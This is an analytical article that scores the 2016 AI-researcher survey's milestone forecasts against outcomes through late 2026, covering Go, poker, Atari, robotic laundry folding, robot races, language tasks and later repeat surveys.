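The survey's figure for AlphaGo's games was a rough estimate, and AlphaGo's published total is about a third of it. But even the first stage of AlphaGo's training used more than three times as many games as Lee had played. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than the version that beat Lee after less than a sixth as many games as the October 2015 version had used, but that was still almost a hundred times as many as Lee had played.

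These totals probably overstate how many games the programs needed. Self-play games are easy to generate, and DeepMind trained AlphaGo's value network on just one position from each. A team trying to stay within the limit would use nearly every position, and could rotate and reflect the board to get eight versions of each.

But training on many positions from each game risks the memorising that spoiled DeepMind's first attempt at a value network, which used 160,000 games. A team with 50,000 games would face the same problem with less than a third of the data, and would need a remedy other than generating more games.

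Labs have also had little reason to try, since even one that wants to study learning from limited experience can choose a task with more practical value. The absence of a published result would therefore be weak evidence that it can't be done.

### What counts as a game

Even a lab that tried might have trouble proving it had succeeded, because the question does not define training or specify which games count.

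The most obvious difficulty is whether to count simulated games. Before each move, a program like AlphaGo explores thousands of possible continuations, and the network learns from the results. Some versions play many of these continuations to the end. If a self-play game lasts 150 moves and the program tries 1,000 continuations before each one, 50,000 games involve 7.5 billion continuations. If every continuation counted as a game, almost any program that searches while it learns would exceed the limit. It is probably fairer to count only completed games, because human players also imagine continuations and Lee's 50,000 games don't include those. But this would let a lab replace practice games with a great deal of computation.

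A program that relies entirely on search and hand-written rules, like the machine Hsu proposed in 2007, trains on no games at all. Under the same reading, if it beat the best players, it would meet the question's literal wording without demonstrating any learning. Some of the survey's Atari questions ruled this out by forbidding game-specific knowledge, but the Go question did not.

It is also unclear whether game records from a model's earlier training should count. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has probably read Go textbooks, commentaries and some game records. Suppose someone trained such a model further on 50,000 complete games and it beat the world champion. A strict judge would also count every game record in its earlier training, though it might be hard to find them all. A more lenient judge might exclude those records because Lee had teachers and studied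 other people's games, which the survey did not count either.

The rest of the questionnaire does not make clear whether a Go program could also train on other material. The question about recognising a new object from one picture explicitly allowed training on pictures of other objects, and the one about playing an unfamiliar computer game allowed training on other games. The Go question includes no such permission. Respondents may have assumed that other training was forbidden, or they may not have thought about it. Go programs in 2016 did not learn from general text, so the issue would hardly have come up.

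It is similarly unclear whether games from failed attempts should count. Before a lab produces a system that learns from 50,000 games, its engineers will probably have trained dozens of versions and kept the settings that worked best. The final system may have trained on only 50,000 games, but its design also depends on the games used to train earlier versions. It is also unclear how to count practice on smaller boards, since a 9-by-9 game is much shorter and simpler than a full-size one.

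These details could decide which group's forecast scores better. At ten years, the fixed-years group's median answer was a 10% chance. The fixed-probabilities group did not answer for that date, but a straight line between its 50% and 90% points gives about 55%. If the task was not feasible by mid-2026, the squared errors are 0.01 for the fixed-years group and 0.30 for the fixed-probabilities group. If it was feasible, they are 0.81 and 0.20. The verdict on feasibility could depend on whether the judge allows language models that had read about Go, so that choice could reverse which group had the better forecast.

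## How the 2016 forecasts scored in 2023 and how repeat surveys changed

Levermore scored all 32 of the survey's tasks, including Go, and the researchers did fairly well overall. They had expected about nine to be feasible by the date he checked, and he judged that ten were. The same organisation asked new groups of researchers about the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, and those answers look much worse.

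### Ten tasks met, nine expected

Levermore made his judgements in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He allowed labs a year to publish, so he compared the public record with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He used only the answers from the fixed-probabilities framing, because none of the dates in the fixed-years framing had arrived.

To work out how many tasks the researchers expected to be achieved, he estimated a rough chance for each task from its three dates and added up the chances. He put four tasks at 5%, 14 at 15%, six at 30%, five at 55%, two at 80% and one at 90%, for a total of 9.35 tasks.

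Estimating each task's chance by drawing a straight line between the forecast dates is slightly more exact. For instance, the researchers gave a 10% chance of AI translating as well as a bilingual person after three years and 50% after seven, so the chance after five and a half years is 35%. This method gives a total of 9.2 tasks.

| Type of task | Number | Expected to be met | Judged met |
|---|---|---|---|
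| Language, speech and code | 14 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Images and video | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Music, mathematics and physics | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The total was nearly right because the researchers were too pessimistic about language and too optimistic about games, and these errors largely offset each other. Levermore also had the impression that AI had moved faster than forecast in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics.

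Eight tasks had median dates within the five and a half years, and AI achieved four of them: winning at poker, grouping unfamiliar objects into classes, sorting very long lists, and answering simple factual questions. It had not achieved the other four, which were playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. AI also achieved six tasks early, each with a median forecast of exactly ten years. Five of these involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, explaining moves in a game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. The sixth was generating a video of a scene from a new angle.

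Some of the forecasts may have missed because labs weren't interested in the tasks. Levermore guessed that if the top labs had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of four unmet tasks: Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task, laundry and the restricted version of Go.

### The score of 0.21

For the Brier score, Levermore rounded down to the highest of the three probabilities whose date had already come, with a minimum of 10%, instead of estimating the chance at exactly five and a half years.

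| Task | Years to 10%, 50% and 90% | Outcome | Chance he used | Squared gap | Straight-line chance | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | Met | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | Not met | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Simple Python code | 3, 10, 20 | Met | 10% | 0.81 | 24% | 0.57 |

Levermore thought that rounding down penalised the researchers unfairly. It did for Python, where they had given a better than 10% chance to a milestone that was reached. But it helped them with Angry Birds, where they were 90% sure that AI would beat the best players within six years. The cut-off fell six months before that date, so the rule treated them as undecided. Over all 32 tasks the two effects nearly cancel, and the straight-line chances give a score of 0.22. Rounding distorts the expected number of tasks achieved more, lowering it to only 6.8.

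The full score is easy to rebuild from his table. Under his rule 24 tasks count as 10%, seven as 50% and one as 90%. AI met six of the 24, so the squared gaps add up to

6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 0.01 = 6.80

and dividing by 32 gives 0.21.

That is better than the 0.25 from giving every task a 50% chance, but most of the improvement comes from predicting roughly how many tasks would be achieved. Someone who expected nine of the 32 but had no idea which nine, and so gave each task a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22.

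### Earlier, later and shuffled dates

Levermore also tested whether the researchers would have scored better if they had been more or less optimistic overall. He multiplied and divided all their dates by 1.2 and by 1.5 and scored the results. The last column repeats his calculation from his table, keeping to the 10% minimum.

| Version of the forecasts | Levermore's score | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
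| 1.5 times later | 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) | 0.24 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The two columns differ for the later forecasts because 13 tasks had a 10% date of exactly five years. Multiplying that date by even 1.2 moves it to six years, past the cut-off. Levermore's figures match his table only if those tasks then count as 0%, although he describes rounding them up to 10%. His figures for the sooner forecasts do not follow from the table under either rule. In the recalculation, the original dates still score best, as he concluded, but by a smaller margin. The scores get worse by about the same amount whether the dates are moved sooner or later, so the researchers as a group were not clearly too optimistic or too pessimistic.

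Levermore then shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got a score of 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers' ranking of the tasks was better than a random one, but hardly better than giving every task the same 28% chance.

### Disputed verdicts

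Readers challenged several of Levermore's verdicts, and he changed two. A verdict's effect on the score depends on the forecast. A task counted as 50% likely adds 0.25 to the sum whether or not AI met it, while reversing the verdict on a task counted as 10% likely changes the final score by 0.025.

| Task | Dispute | Final verdict | Score if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft players | DeepMind's program outranked 99.8% of players but had not beaten the champions | Changed to not met | 0.21 |
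| Explain moves in a game | ChatGPT could describe its reasons for moves | Changed to met | 0.19 |
| Sort very long lists | Whether the program was of the kind the question described | Met | 0.21 |
| Write simple Python code | Whether a model trained on public code had been "given only" a specification and examples | Met | 0.19 |
| Write a good high-school essay | Whether chatbots' essays earned high marks | Not met | 0.24 |
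| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Zhang and colleagues counted it as achieved in 2020 | Not met | 0.24 |

Levermore's two changes raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21, entirely because of the task about explaining moves. His evidence for that task was thin. ChatGPT explained its moves well when he played Scrabble with it. He then asked it to imagine watching another program play an Atari game and describe what that program was doing, but a fluent account of an imaginary game does not show that a system can explain real choices.

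On sorting, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected to counting language models but deferred to Levermore, who had relied on a specialised sorting program. They did not settle the Python question, which depends on whether "given" includes what a model saw in training. For the essay milestone, Levermore cited a teacher who gave two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. A reader then pointed to better work by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Levermore kept his verdict because he thought Bing had come too late, but he calculated that counting it would raise the score to 0.24.

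He gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks met. If all the doubtful tasks were among those counted as having a 10% chance, the score would be 0.14 with seven met and 0.34 with 15, and 0.34 is worse than guessing. The finding that the total was about right is therefore more reliable than the score.

### How good the 2016 forecasts were

Later in 2023, Alexander gave a more enthusiastic assessment in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He accepted all ten of Levermore's successes and added the essay task, which he dated to 2023, the researchers' median. He counted six tasks that arrived before their median dates and six that arrived after, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". His own dates support the count of six early tasks, but the number of late ones could be anywhere from five to eight, because three tasks arrived within a year of their median dates and could be counted either way.

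This result depended heavily on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, about three months before Levermore's cut-off. By Alexander's count, it was the first system to meet five of the milestones, all through a single advance in language models. If Levermore had judged the same forecasts in October 2022, he would have found about five tasks met and eight or nine expected, and the researchers would have looked too optimistic.

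Both assessments also rely on the fixed-probabilities answers, which tend to be earlier. For poker, the median wait under fixed probabilities was three years, or mid-2019. This matched the result, since in July 2019 Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published Pluribus, a program that beat top players at Texas hold 'em. When Zhang and colleagues combined both framings, the same survey gave a median date of mid-2021, two years too late. For beating professional testers at all Atari games, the fixed-probabilities median was 2026 and the combined median was late 2033.

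Part of that difference may come from how the answers were combined. Zhang's team took the median of the numbers that describe each respondent's curve, whereas the 2016 paper averaged the curves themselves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each response and combining the curves both require judgement. Whether the 2016 researchers were right to within a year therefore depends partly on which of their answers are used.

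### The 2019 survey

In autumn 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and used forecasts from 296. They repeated 18 of the 2016 milestones, added four, and got about 37 forecasts for each. They also replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public".

Of the 18 dates, 13 moved earlier in 2019, even though the new wording is a harder standard. If opinions about AI had not changed, the dates should have stayed the same or moved later. The median date for a machine-written *New York Times* bestseller went from 2059 to 2034, and the dates for two mathematics tasks also moved earlier by more than a decade. Whether the overall changes were statistically significant depended on which test the team used.

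By contrast, the median forecast for when AI would win at Angry Birds moved later, from 2020.6 in the first survey to 2022.8 in the second, conducted three years afterward. Respondents in both surveys expected AI to reach this milestone before any other on the list.

Zhang and colleagues did their own check of the 2016 forecasts up to 1 January 2022. The forecasts implied that 3.92 milestones would be achieved by then (95% range one to seven), and the team counted two, poker and Atari. The 2019 respondents' forecasts implied 1.65, and the team counted one. Neither gap is statistically significant, but both are in the direction of too much optimism, as expected for a check made before ChatGPT.

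The researchers surveyed in 2019 had little warning of the Atari milestone. Their median forecast was 2024, but DeepMind published Agent57 in March 2020, five or six months after most of them had answered. Zhang's team accepted the program as meeting the milestone.

### The same tasks in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts returned to the original word "feasible" and asked about all 32 tasks again in summer 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. The wording stayed the same apart from what Grace and colleagues call minor edits for accuracy, made between 2016 and 2022. They kept even the tasks they might have considered already achieved.

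Grace and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023, the median dates for 21 tasks moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, with an average change of one year earlier. The count alone is weak evidence of a trend, because if each task were equally likely to move either way, at least 21 of the 32 would move earlier about one time in 18. The average is more informative once the time between surveys is included. They were about 14 months apart, so a date one year earlier means that the expected wait fell by a little over two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

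Since 2016, by contrast, most dates have moved later. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. In Alexander's list of the 2016 and 2022 medians for all 32 tasks, 27 dates moved later and five earlier, with a median change of three years later. He described this as halfway between two extremes. The dates would not have moved if the researchers had learned nothing new and held to their forecasts, and would have moved six years later if they always gave the same number of years from the time of the survey.

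Splitting his list by the original wait gives a clearer picture.

| Median wait in 2016 | Tasks | Median change in the date by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 13 | 5 years later |
| Exactly 10 years | 15 | 1 year later |
| 20 years or more | 4 | 19 years earlier |

The answers had converged by 2022, when the median wait was exactly five years for 16 of the 32 tasks, including assembling Lego, transcribing speech, folding laundry and winning at poker. Someone who said "ten years" in 2016 and someone who said "five years" in 2022 appear to agree on a date of about 2026 or 2027, but both may just have picked a round number. Some convergence would also happen by chance, because each 2016 median came from only about 20 people, and unusually high or low results tend to be less extreme when a survey is repeated.

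Researchers surveyed in 2022 underestimated progress on school essays and easily searched factual questions, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses their answers as evidence that experts consistently underestimate progress. But the median forecasts from the 2016 survey were 2023 for the essay, which was exactly right by Alexander's dates, and 2021 for the factual questions, which was a year too early. Across the two surveys, the forecasts for these tasks were inconsistent more than they were consistently pessimistic.

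### Future dates for things already done

Respondents to the 2022 survey gave a median date of 2027 for AI playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although Pluribus had beaten top poker players three years before the survey. They also expected AI to group unfamiliar objects and write simple Python code in 2025, but Alexander dated both achievements to 2021.

There are several possible reasons. Respondents may not have known about the results, since many of the tasks were probably outside their specialty. They may have applied a stricter standard than the judges. No program had entered the World Series of Poker, for instance, and Levermore's readers had argued over what the Python question required. Or respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask when something would happen if it already had.

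A stricter standard does not explain the poker answer very well, because the question was only about feasibility and a program that had already beaten champions should not have needed five more years. The idea that a trick question confused respondents is easier to test, because ChatGPT met five of the milestones within four months of the survey closing. Nobody had done those tasks at the time of the survey, so they were not trick questions, and the right answer was "almost immediately". Alexander reports that the median forecasts for the five were five, four, five, nine and ten years, no shorter than for tasks that remained unsolved. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did.

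Alexander also counted nine tasks that arrived earlier than the 2022 medians and none that arrived later. No task could have been late when he wrote in 2023, because the earliest of those medians was 2024. His stronger evidence is that eight of the nine arrived before the date by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance of arriving.

If people expect a wait of about five years for a task that is finished, one that is months away and one that is still unsolved, their answer says little about the task. It is therefore hard to credit the 2016 respondents with much foresight about particular tasks, even though their total was good. They gave similar waits for many of the same tasks, and those waits happened to end around the time language models became good enough to do them. This also weakens the evidence from shifts between surveys, although the fall in expected waits from 2022 to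 2023 makes sense for people who had just seen ChatGPT.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" at the end of October 2025, according to its *FAQ*. There, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defended their methods but listed as a serious limitation that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". She noted that individual answers vary so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, but this does not show whether the group's combined forecast is any good.

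## Which game, robotics, language and creative milestones had arrived by late 2026

When Levermore judged the 2016 survey's tasks in February 2023, most of their median dates were still in the future. By December 2026, the dates had passed for 21 of the 29 tasks that remain after excluding the restricted Go question and the two mathematics tasks. AI achieved at least 12 of the 29 early or on time, mostly in language and images. Five are late, all involving games or robots that handle objects.

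The dates are the aggregate medians from Grace and colleagues, which combine both framings, counted from the end of May 2016. A task is "on time" if AI first did it within six months of the median date. It is late if AI first did it after that, or if the date has passed and nobody has shown that AI can do it. It is disputed if the verdict depends on how one reads the wording or the evidence.

### Poker, StarCraft and Atari

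The poker task was to play "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", and the median forecast was January 2020. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold 'em. Those were two-player games, whereas the main event of the World Series seats many more people at a table. Pluribus came closer in July 2019, when it played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals and won about five big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand).

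Pluribus trained by playing against copies of itself. For each decision, it calculated how much better or worse the alternatives would have done and added the differences to running totals called regrets. It then chose each action in proportion to its positive regret. If folding has a regret of −20, calling 30 and raising 10, the program never folds, calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. In two-player poker, this procedure provably approaches a strategy that does not lose in the long run, but there is no such guarantee for six players, so the evidence that it worked had to come from the match.

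Pluribus started every hand with the same number of chips, whereas tournament players' chips grow and shrink until only one player has any left. A large lab could probably have adapted the program within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires, so the forecast was on time. The wording doesn't require a tournament win, which would be a poor test because thousands of people enter and even the best player usually loses.

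The StarCraft task had a median forecast of mid-2022. The full wording from AI Impacts required a program to beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time, and to do so "given a video of the screen". DeepMind's AlphaStar met neither condition. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each, but that version could view all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. Komincz then beat a version that had to use the camera. The final version, published in October 2019, also used a camera view and outranked 99.8% of players.

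Even the final version received a list of visible units from the game's software, with their types, positions and health, so it never had to recognise a unit from an image. Image recognition was good enough by 2019 that a large lab could perhaps have added this step. The gap in skill between the system and the champions was probably the bigger obstacle. Among 100,000 ranked players, the top 0.2% would be 200 people, and the survey asked about the very best of them.

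Whether AI has reached the "all Atari games" milestone depends on which games count. DeepMind's Agent57, published in March 2020, beat a professional tester's scores on all 57 games in the set that researchers normally use. It had 32 ways of playing, from one that pursued only points to others that also earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. A controller tried them and favoured whichever was working best, much as Monte Carlo tree search divides its effort between moves. But several hundred games exist for the Atari 2600 console. Zhang and colleagues accepted the 57 games as enough, but Levermore did not. If they are enough, the milestone arrived five years before its median forecast date of March 2025.

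Agent57 needed 78 billion frames of practice to pass the tester on Skiing, its slowest game, which is about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. The survey set no limit on practice for this task, but another task was to outperform novices on half of all Atari games after only 20 minutes of play, about a millionth of the time Agent57 spent on Skiing. In 2021 EfficientZero's median score across 26 games was above the human reference after two hours of play per game. That was far less practice than Agent57 needed, but it was six times the survey's limit, and the human reference was a tester rather than a novice. The median forecast date for the 20-minute task, January 2023, passed without a public success.

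Respondents asked about fixed years gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best Angry Birds players within ten years, the highest probability for any of the survey's 32 tasks. The median date for this milestone was mid-2019. Players of the game use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and the competition named in the question tests programs on levels they have not seen before. As of February 2023, Levermore had found no program that beat the best players, so any success since then would have come more than three years after the median date.

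### Robots that fold and build

The task was to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The median forecast date was January 2022. The respondents given fixed probabilities were 90% sure that the task would be feasible by mid-2026.

In 2022 the best robots still folded laundry much more slowly than people. SpeedFolding used a neural network, trained on 4,300 examples, to choose where its two arms should grip a crumpled garment. NPR (2022) reported that it folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, compared with three to six for earlier systems, and succeeded 93% of the time. NPR also cited a dry cleaner's estimate that a person folds an average load in 20 minutes. If a load has 30 garments, that is 90 an hour, more than twice the robot's best rate.

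Reliability has since improved more than speed. According to The European's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours*, Dyna Robotics measured its DYNA-1 system at 60% of human throughput with a 99.4% success rate. Eight hundred napkins in 24 hours is about 33 an hour, which implies a human rate of about 56 an hour, or more than a minute per napkin. That is slow for a person, so either the fold was elaborate or the comparison favored the robot. heise online reports that the machines run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries.

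The latest result became public in November 2026. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot from the French company Gobano Robotics that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. By the company's account, it folded 99.5% of the towels successfully at 68% of a human worker's throughput, so it did as much in 18 hours as a person would in about 12. A laundry might well buy such a robot, but the survey asked for human speed, and Gobano's machine folds only white towels, while staff in a clothing shop fold shirts, trousers and jumpers.

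Mixed clothing is much harder. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University explains that a shirt may be inside out, with one sleeve under another garment, and that when a robot lifts one corner, the rest changes shape. Fung wrote in October that no robot could yet reliably do the whole job of laundry, and that even folding remained a challenge. A year earlier, Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* also concluded that people were still better.

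Several companies now sell or are preparing home robots that fold laundry. PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) reports that Weave Robotics opened preorders for its Isaac 1 at $7,999. Sunday, another home-robot company, says the reliability its robots gain from in-house practice carries over to homes they have never seen. Neither a sale nor a company's demonstration shows that a robot folds as fast as a shop assistant. Some demonstrations also don't show autonomy, because, as DeGeurin notes, a person wearing a headset may be steering the robot. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) therefore leaves out robots that follow a script or a remote operator, and by that standard the laundry task is almost five years late.

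The LEGO task is about two years late. It requires a robot without specialised hardware to assemble "any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions". Robot arms can stack standard bricks into small structures, and in 2025 the company Generalist showed arms copying a structure that a person had just built. But some sets have thousands of parts, including tiny or flexible ones, and to build them a robot would have to follow printed diagrams for hours without a serious mistake.

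### The race in Beijing

Robots have done much better at running than at folding. The median forecast date for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest people over 5 kilometres of city streets was March 2028. On 19 April 2026, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) compares this with the human record of about 57 minutes, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in March.

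No one has staged the 5-kilometre race, but average speeds over the half-marathon allow a comparison.

| Runner | Half-marathon | Average time per 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| Winning robot, 2025 | 2:40:42 | 38:05 |
| Jacob Kiplimo's record, 2026 | 57:20 | 13:35 |
| Winning robot, 2026 | 50:26 | 11:57 |
| Fastest remote-controlled robot, 2026 | 48:19 | 11:27 |

The men's road record for 5 kilometres is 12:49, and the winning robot, which steered itself, held a faster pace than that for more than four times the distance. A remote-controlled robot crossed the line first, but the organisers' scoring favoured autonomous entries, and a robot with a human driver probably shouldn't count in a survey about AI.

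Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) gives reasons for caution. The robots ran in their own lane, and the winner hit a barricade near the end, fell and had to be helped up. None of the world's fastest runners took part, and the fastest man there finished in 1:07:47. A strict judge could insist on a proper race without helpers. But the question was about feasibility, and the task was feasible almost two years early, since a robot that averages 52 seconds under the record could lose some time to a fall and still win.

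In August, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*, robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing beat the men's world records for 100, 400 and 1,500 metres, under the Games' own rules. The fastest ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58.

A forecaster looking at the robots of April 2025 could easily have failed to predict this. Only six of 21 robots finished that year's half-marathon, and the winner's time was almost three times the human record. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators had to guide most of the robots throughout the race. Twelve months later, the winning speed had more than tripled. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University quoted in Smithsonian magazine, attributes the result more to Chinese hardware manufacturing than to any scientific advance.

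The fixed-probability questions produced the better forecast for the race, and the fixed-year questions produced the better one for laundry. With fixed probabilities, the median wait for the race was ten years, or mid-2026, which was right to within two months. With fixed years, respondents gave it only a 30% chance by then. No robot had met the laundry milestone by mid-2026, so the fixed-year group's 55% chance has a squared error of 0.30, compared with 0.81 for the fixed-probability group's 90%.

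### Speech, code, essays and translation

Levermore counted seven language tasks as met in February 2023, none of them later than its aggregate median forecast. One was answering easily searched factual questions, which was met after the fixed-probabilities date but before the aggregate date of August 2023.

The survey asked when AI would transcribe speech with varied accents and background noise as accurately as a typical person, and the median forecast was March 2024. OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio, in September 2022. On clear recordings, it came close to the accuracy of professional transcribers, who are more accurate than a typical person.

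The Python task was to write short, readable programs, such as one that sorts a list, from a specification and a few examples. A standard test of 164 small problems is almost the same. Models write each function from a description, often with examples, and pass if the code works when run. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex solved 29% of these problems at the first attempt and 70% when it could make 100 attempts. By 2024 the best models solved over 90% at the first attempt. The median forecast was August 2024, which was too late even if the milestone required over 90%.

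The forecast for school essays was among the furthest off. The survey's milestone was a history essay that would earn a high-school student good marks and get past plagiarism detectors, and the median forecast was January 2026. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, an American high-school exam that includes essays. Plagiarism detectors in 2016 looked for passages copied from other texts, so newly written text generally gets past them. Detectors of AI writing came later and the survey did not mention them, but someone who thinks an essay must also get past those could still dispute that the milestone was met.

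Translation arrived roughly on time. The survey set a modest standard, the level of a bilingual person who is "unskilled at translation", but applied it to most types of text and most popular languages. The median forecast was mid-2024. By that year, GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior professional translators when translating between English and Chinese or Russian, though more than experienced ones. A bilingual person with no training in translation should do worse than a junior professional.

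Telephone banking is harder to judge. An operator has to handle "many one-off tasks", and a machine must not annoy customers more than a person would. In July 2025, almost a year after the median date, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing an AI voice system for calls. It reversed the cuts in August and apologised. This shows that one bank's system could not replace those staff, but the best labs might have been able to build a better one. Banks also have security rules and old software that would slow down even a very capable system.

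Whether the reading-aloud milestone had arrived depends on the listener. By 2025, ordinary people could barely tell short clips of cloned voices from real recordings. The survey's test is much harder because it specified an expert listener and a voice actor, who has to sustain a performance over a whole passage.

### Songs and books

Two of the three creative tasks have median forecast dates in 2027, so they cannot be late yet. One is to compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output it as a complete audio file. Commercial services such as Suno already produce complete songs from a short description, so the remaining question is whether the songs are good enough.

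In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads, where a few thousand sales can be enough for first place because few people still buy downloads. This doesn't meet the Top 40 milestone, since "Top 40" usually means the upper part of Billboard's Hot 100, which also counts streaming and radio play across all genres. Another AI act, Xania Monet, entered a Billboard radio chart for adult R&B the same month, but that isn't the Top 40 either, and her creator, Telisha Jones, writes the lyrics herself.

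Chart success is also an imperfect measure of whether a song is good enough. Most songs of Top 40 quality never chart because they lack promotion, while a mediocre AI song might chart because people are curious about AI. If the survey's question is about quality, AI may have met the standard without a chart entry.

The second task was to produce a song that experienced listeners could not distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. In April 2023 an anonymous songwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", with AI vocals that imitated Drake and the Weeknd. Many listeners found the voices convincing, but a person had written and performed the song, and AI had changed only the voice. Song generators have since become able to write and perform songs too, but their makers usually block requests for named artists, which makes a fair public test less likely even if the task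 is feasible.

Writing a *New York Times* bestseller has the latest median forecast of the 29 tasks, mid-2049. Language models can write novel-length text, and books made with them are common in online shops. Making the list requires heavy sales in a short time, and the milestone couldn't be counted as met until the publisher admitted that a machine wrote the book. A machine-written book could therefore make the list without anyone recognizing the milestone, which was not possible with Go.

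### Tasks that lack a clean test

Some tasks are hard to judge because no one has run the experiment the survey described. One task was to recognise a new object, such as a platypus, after seeing a single labelled picture of it. Current models can identify a platypus easily, but their training data included thousands of pictures of one. A fair test would use objects absent from the training data and compare the models with people in varied real scenes.

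The two tasks about unfamiliar languages have the same problem. In the first, a system can use unlimited subtitled films to learn to translate speech in a new language. This approach works, since Whisper's training included 125,000 hours of foreign speech paired with English text, which is much the same kind of material. But the survey's version requires a language for which the system has no other data, so a lab would first have to remove everything else about that language from the training data.

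The second milestone required a system to use one bilingual document to translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts could. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro translated from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same materials: a grammar of some 500 pages, a word list and about 400 example sentences. This was more help than the survey allowed, and matching one learner is easier than matching a team of experts. The survey's median forecast for this milestone is 2033.

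The remaining tasks include discovering the physical laws of a virtual world and learning a randomly chosen computer game well enough in ten minutes to match a novice. Programs could already recover equations from tables of measurements by 2020, but the first task also requires the system to design and run the experiments. Neither task has passed its median forecast date, and a lab with the best models of 2026 might manage one or both if it tried.

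### The 29 tasks in December 2026

| Task | Median wait in years | Median date | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Games** | | | | |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | Jan 2020 | Pluribus, July 2019 | On time |
| Beat the best at StarCraft 2 from video | 6 | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar met neither condition | Late |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 3 | Mid-2019 | Unmet in February 2023 | Late |
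| Beat testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | Mar 2025 | Agent57 did so on 57 games in 2020 | Disputed |
| Beat novices at half of Atari in 20 minutes | 6.6 | Jan 2023 | EfficientZero took two hours | Late |
| Play a random game after 10 minutes | 12.4 | Oct 2028 | No clean test | Not yet |
| **Robotics** | | | | |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.6 | Jan 2022 | Towels at 68% of human throughput | Late |
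| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | Oct 2024 | Small brick structures only | Late |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 11.8 | Mar 2028 | Half-marathon in 50:26, April 2026 | Early |
| **Language, speech and code** | | | | |
| Transcribe speech | 7.8 | Mar 2024 | Whisper, 2022 | Early |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 8 | Mid-2024 | GPT-4 level with junior translators | On time |
| Sort very long lists | 6.2 | Aug 2022 | Met by February 2023 | On time |
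| Write simple Python code | 8.2 | Aug 2024 | Codex, 2021, and its successors | Early |
| Answer factual questions | 7.2 | Aug 2023 | Met by February 2023 | Early |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 9.8 | Mar 2026 | Met by February 2023 | Early |
| Answer questions without definite answers | 10 | Mid-2026 | Met by February 2023 | Early |
| Write a high-school essay | 9.6 | Jan 2026 | GPT-4's history exam, 2023 | Early |
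| Explain its moves in games | 10.2 | Aug 2026 | ChatGPT's accounts, of uncertain accuracy | Disputed |
| Do telephone banking | 8.2 | Aug 2024 | One bank reversed its job cuts | Disputed |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 9 | Mid-2025 | Fools ordinary listeners in short clips | Disputed |
| Learn a language from subtitled films | 10 | Mid-2026 | Similar training works | Disputed |
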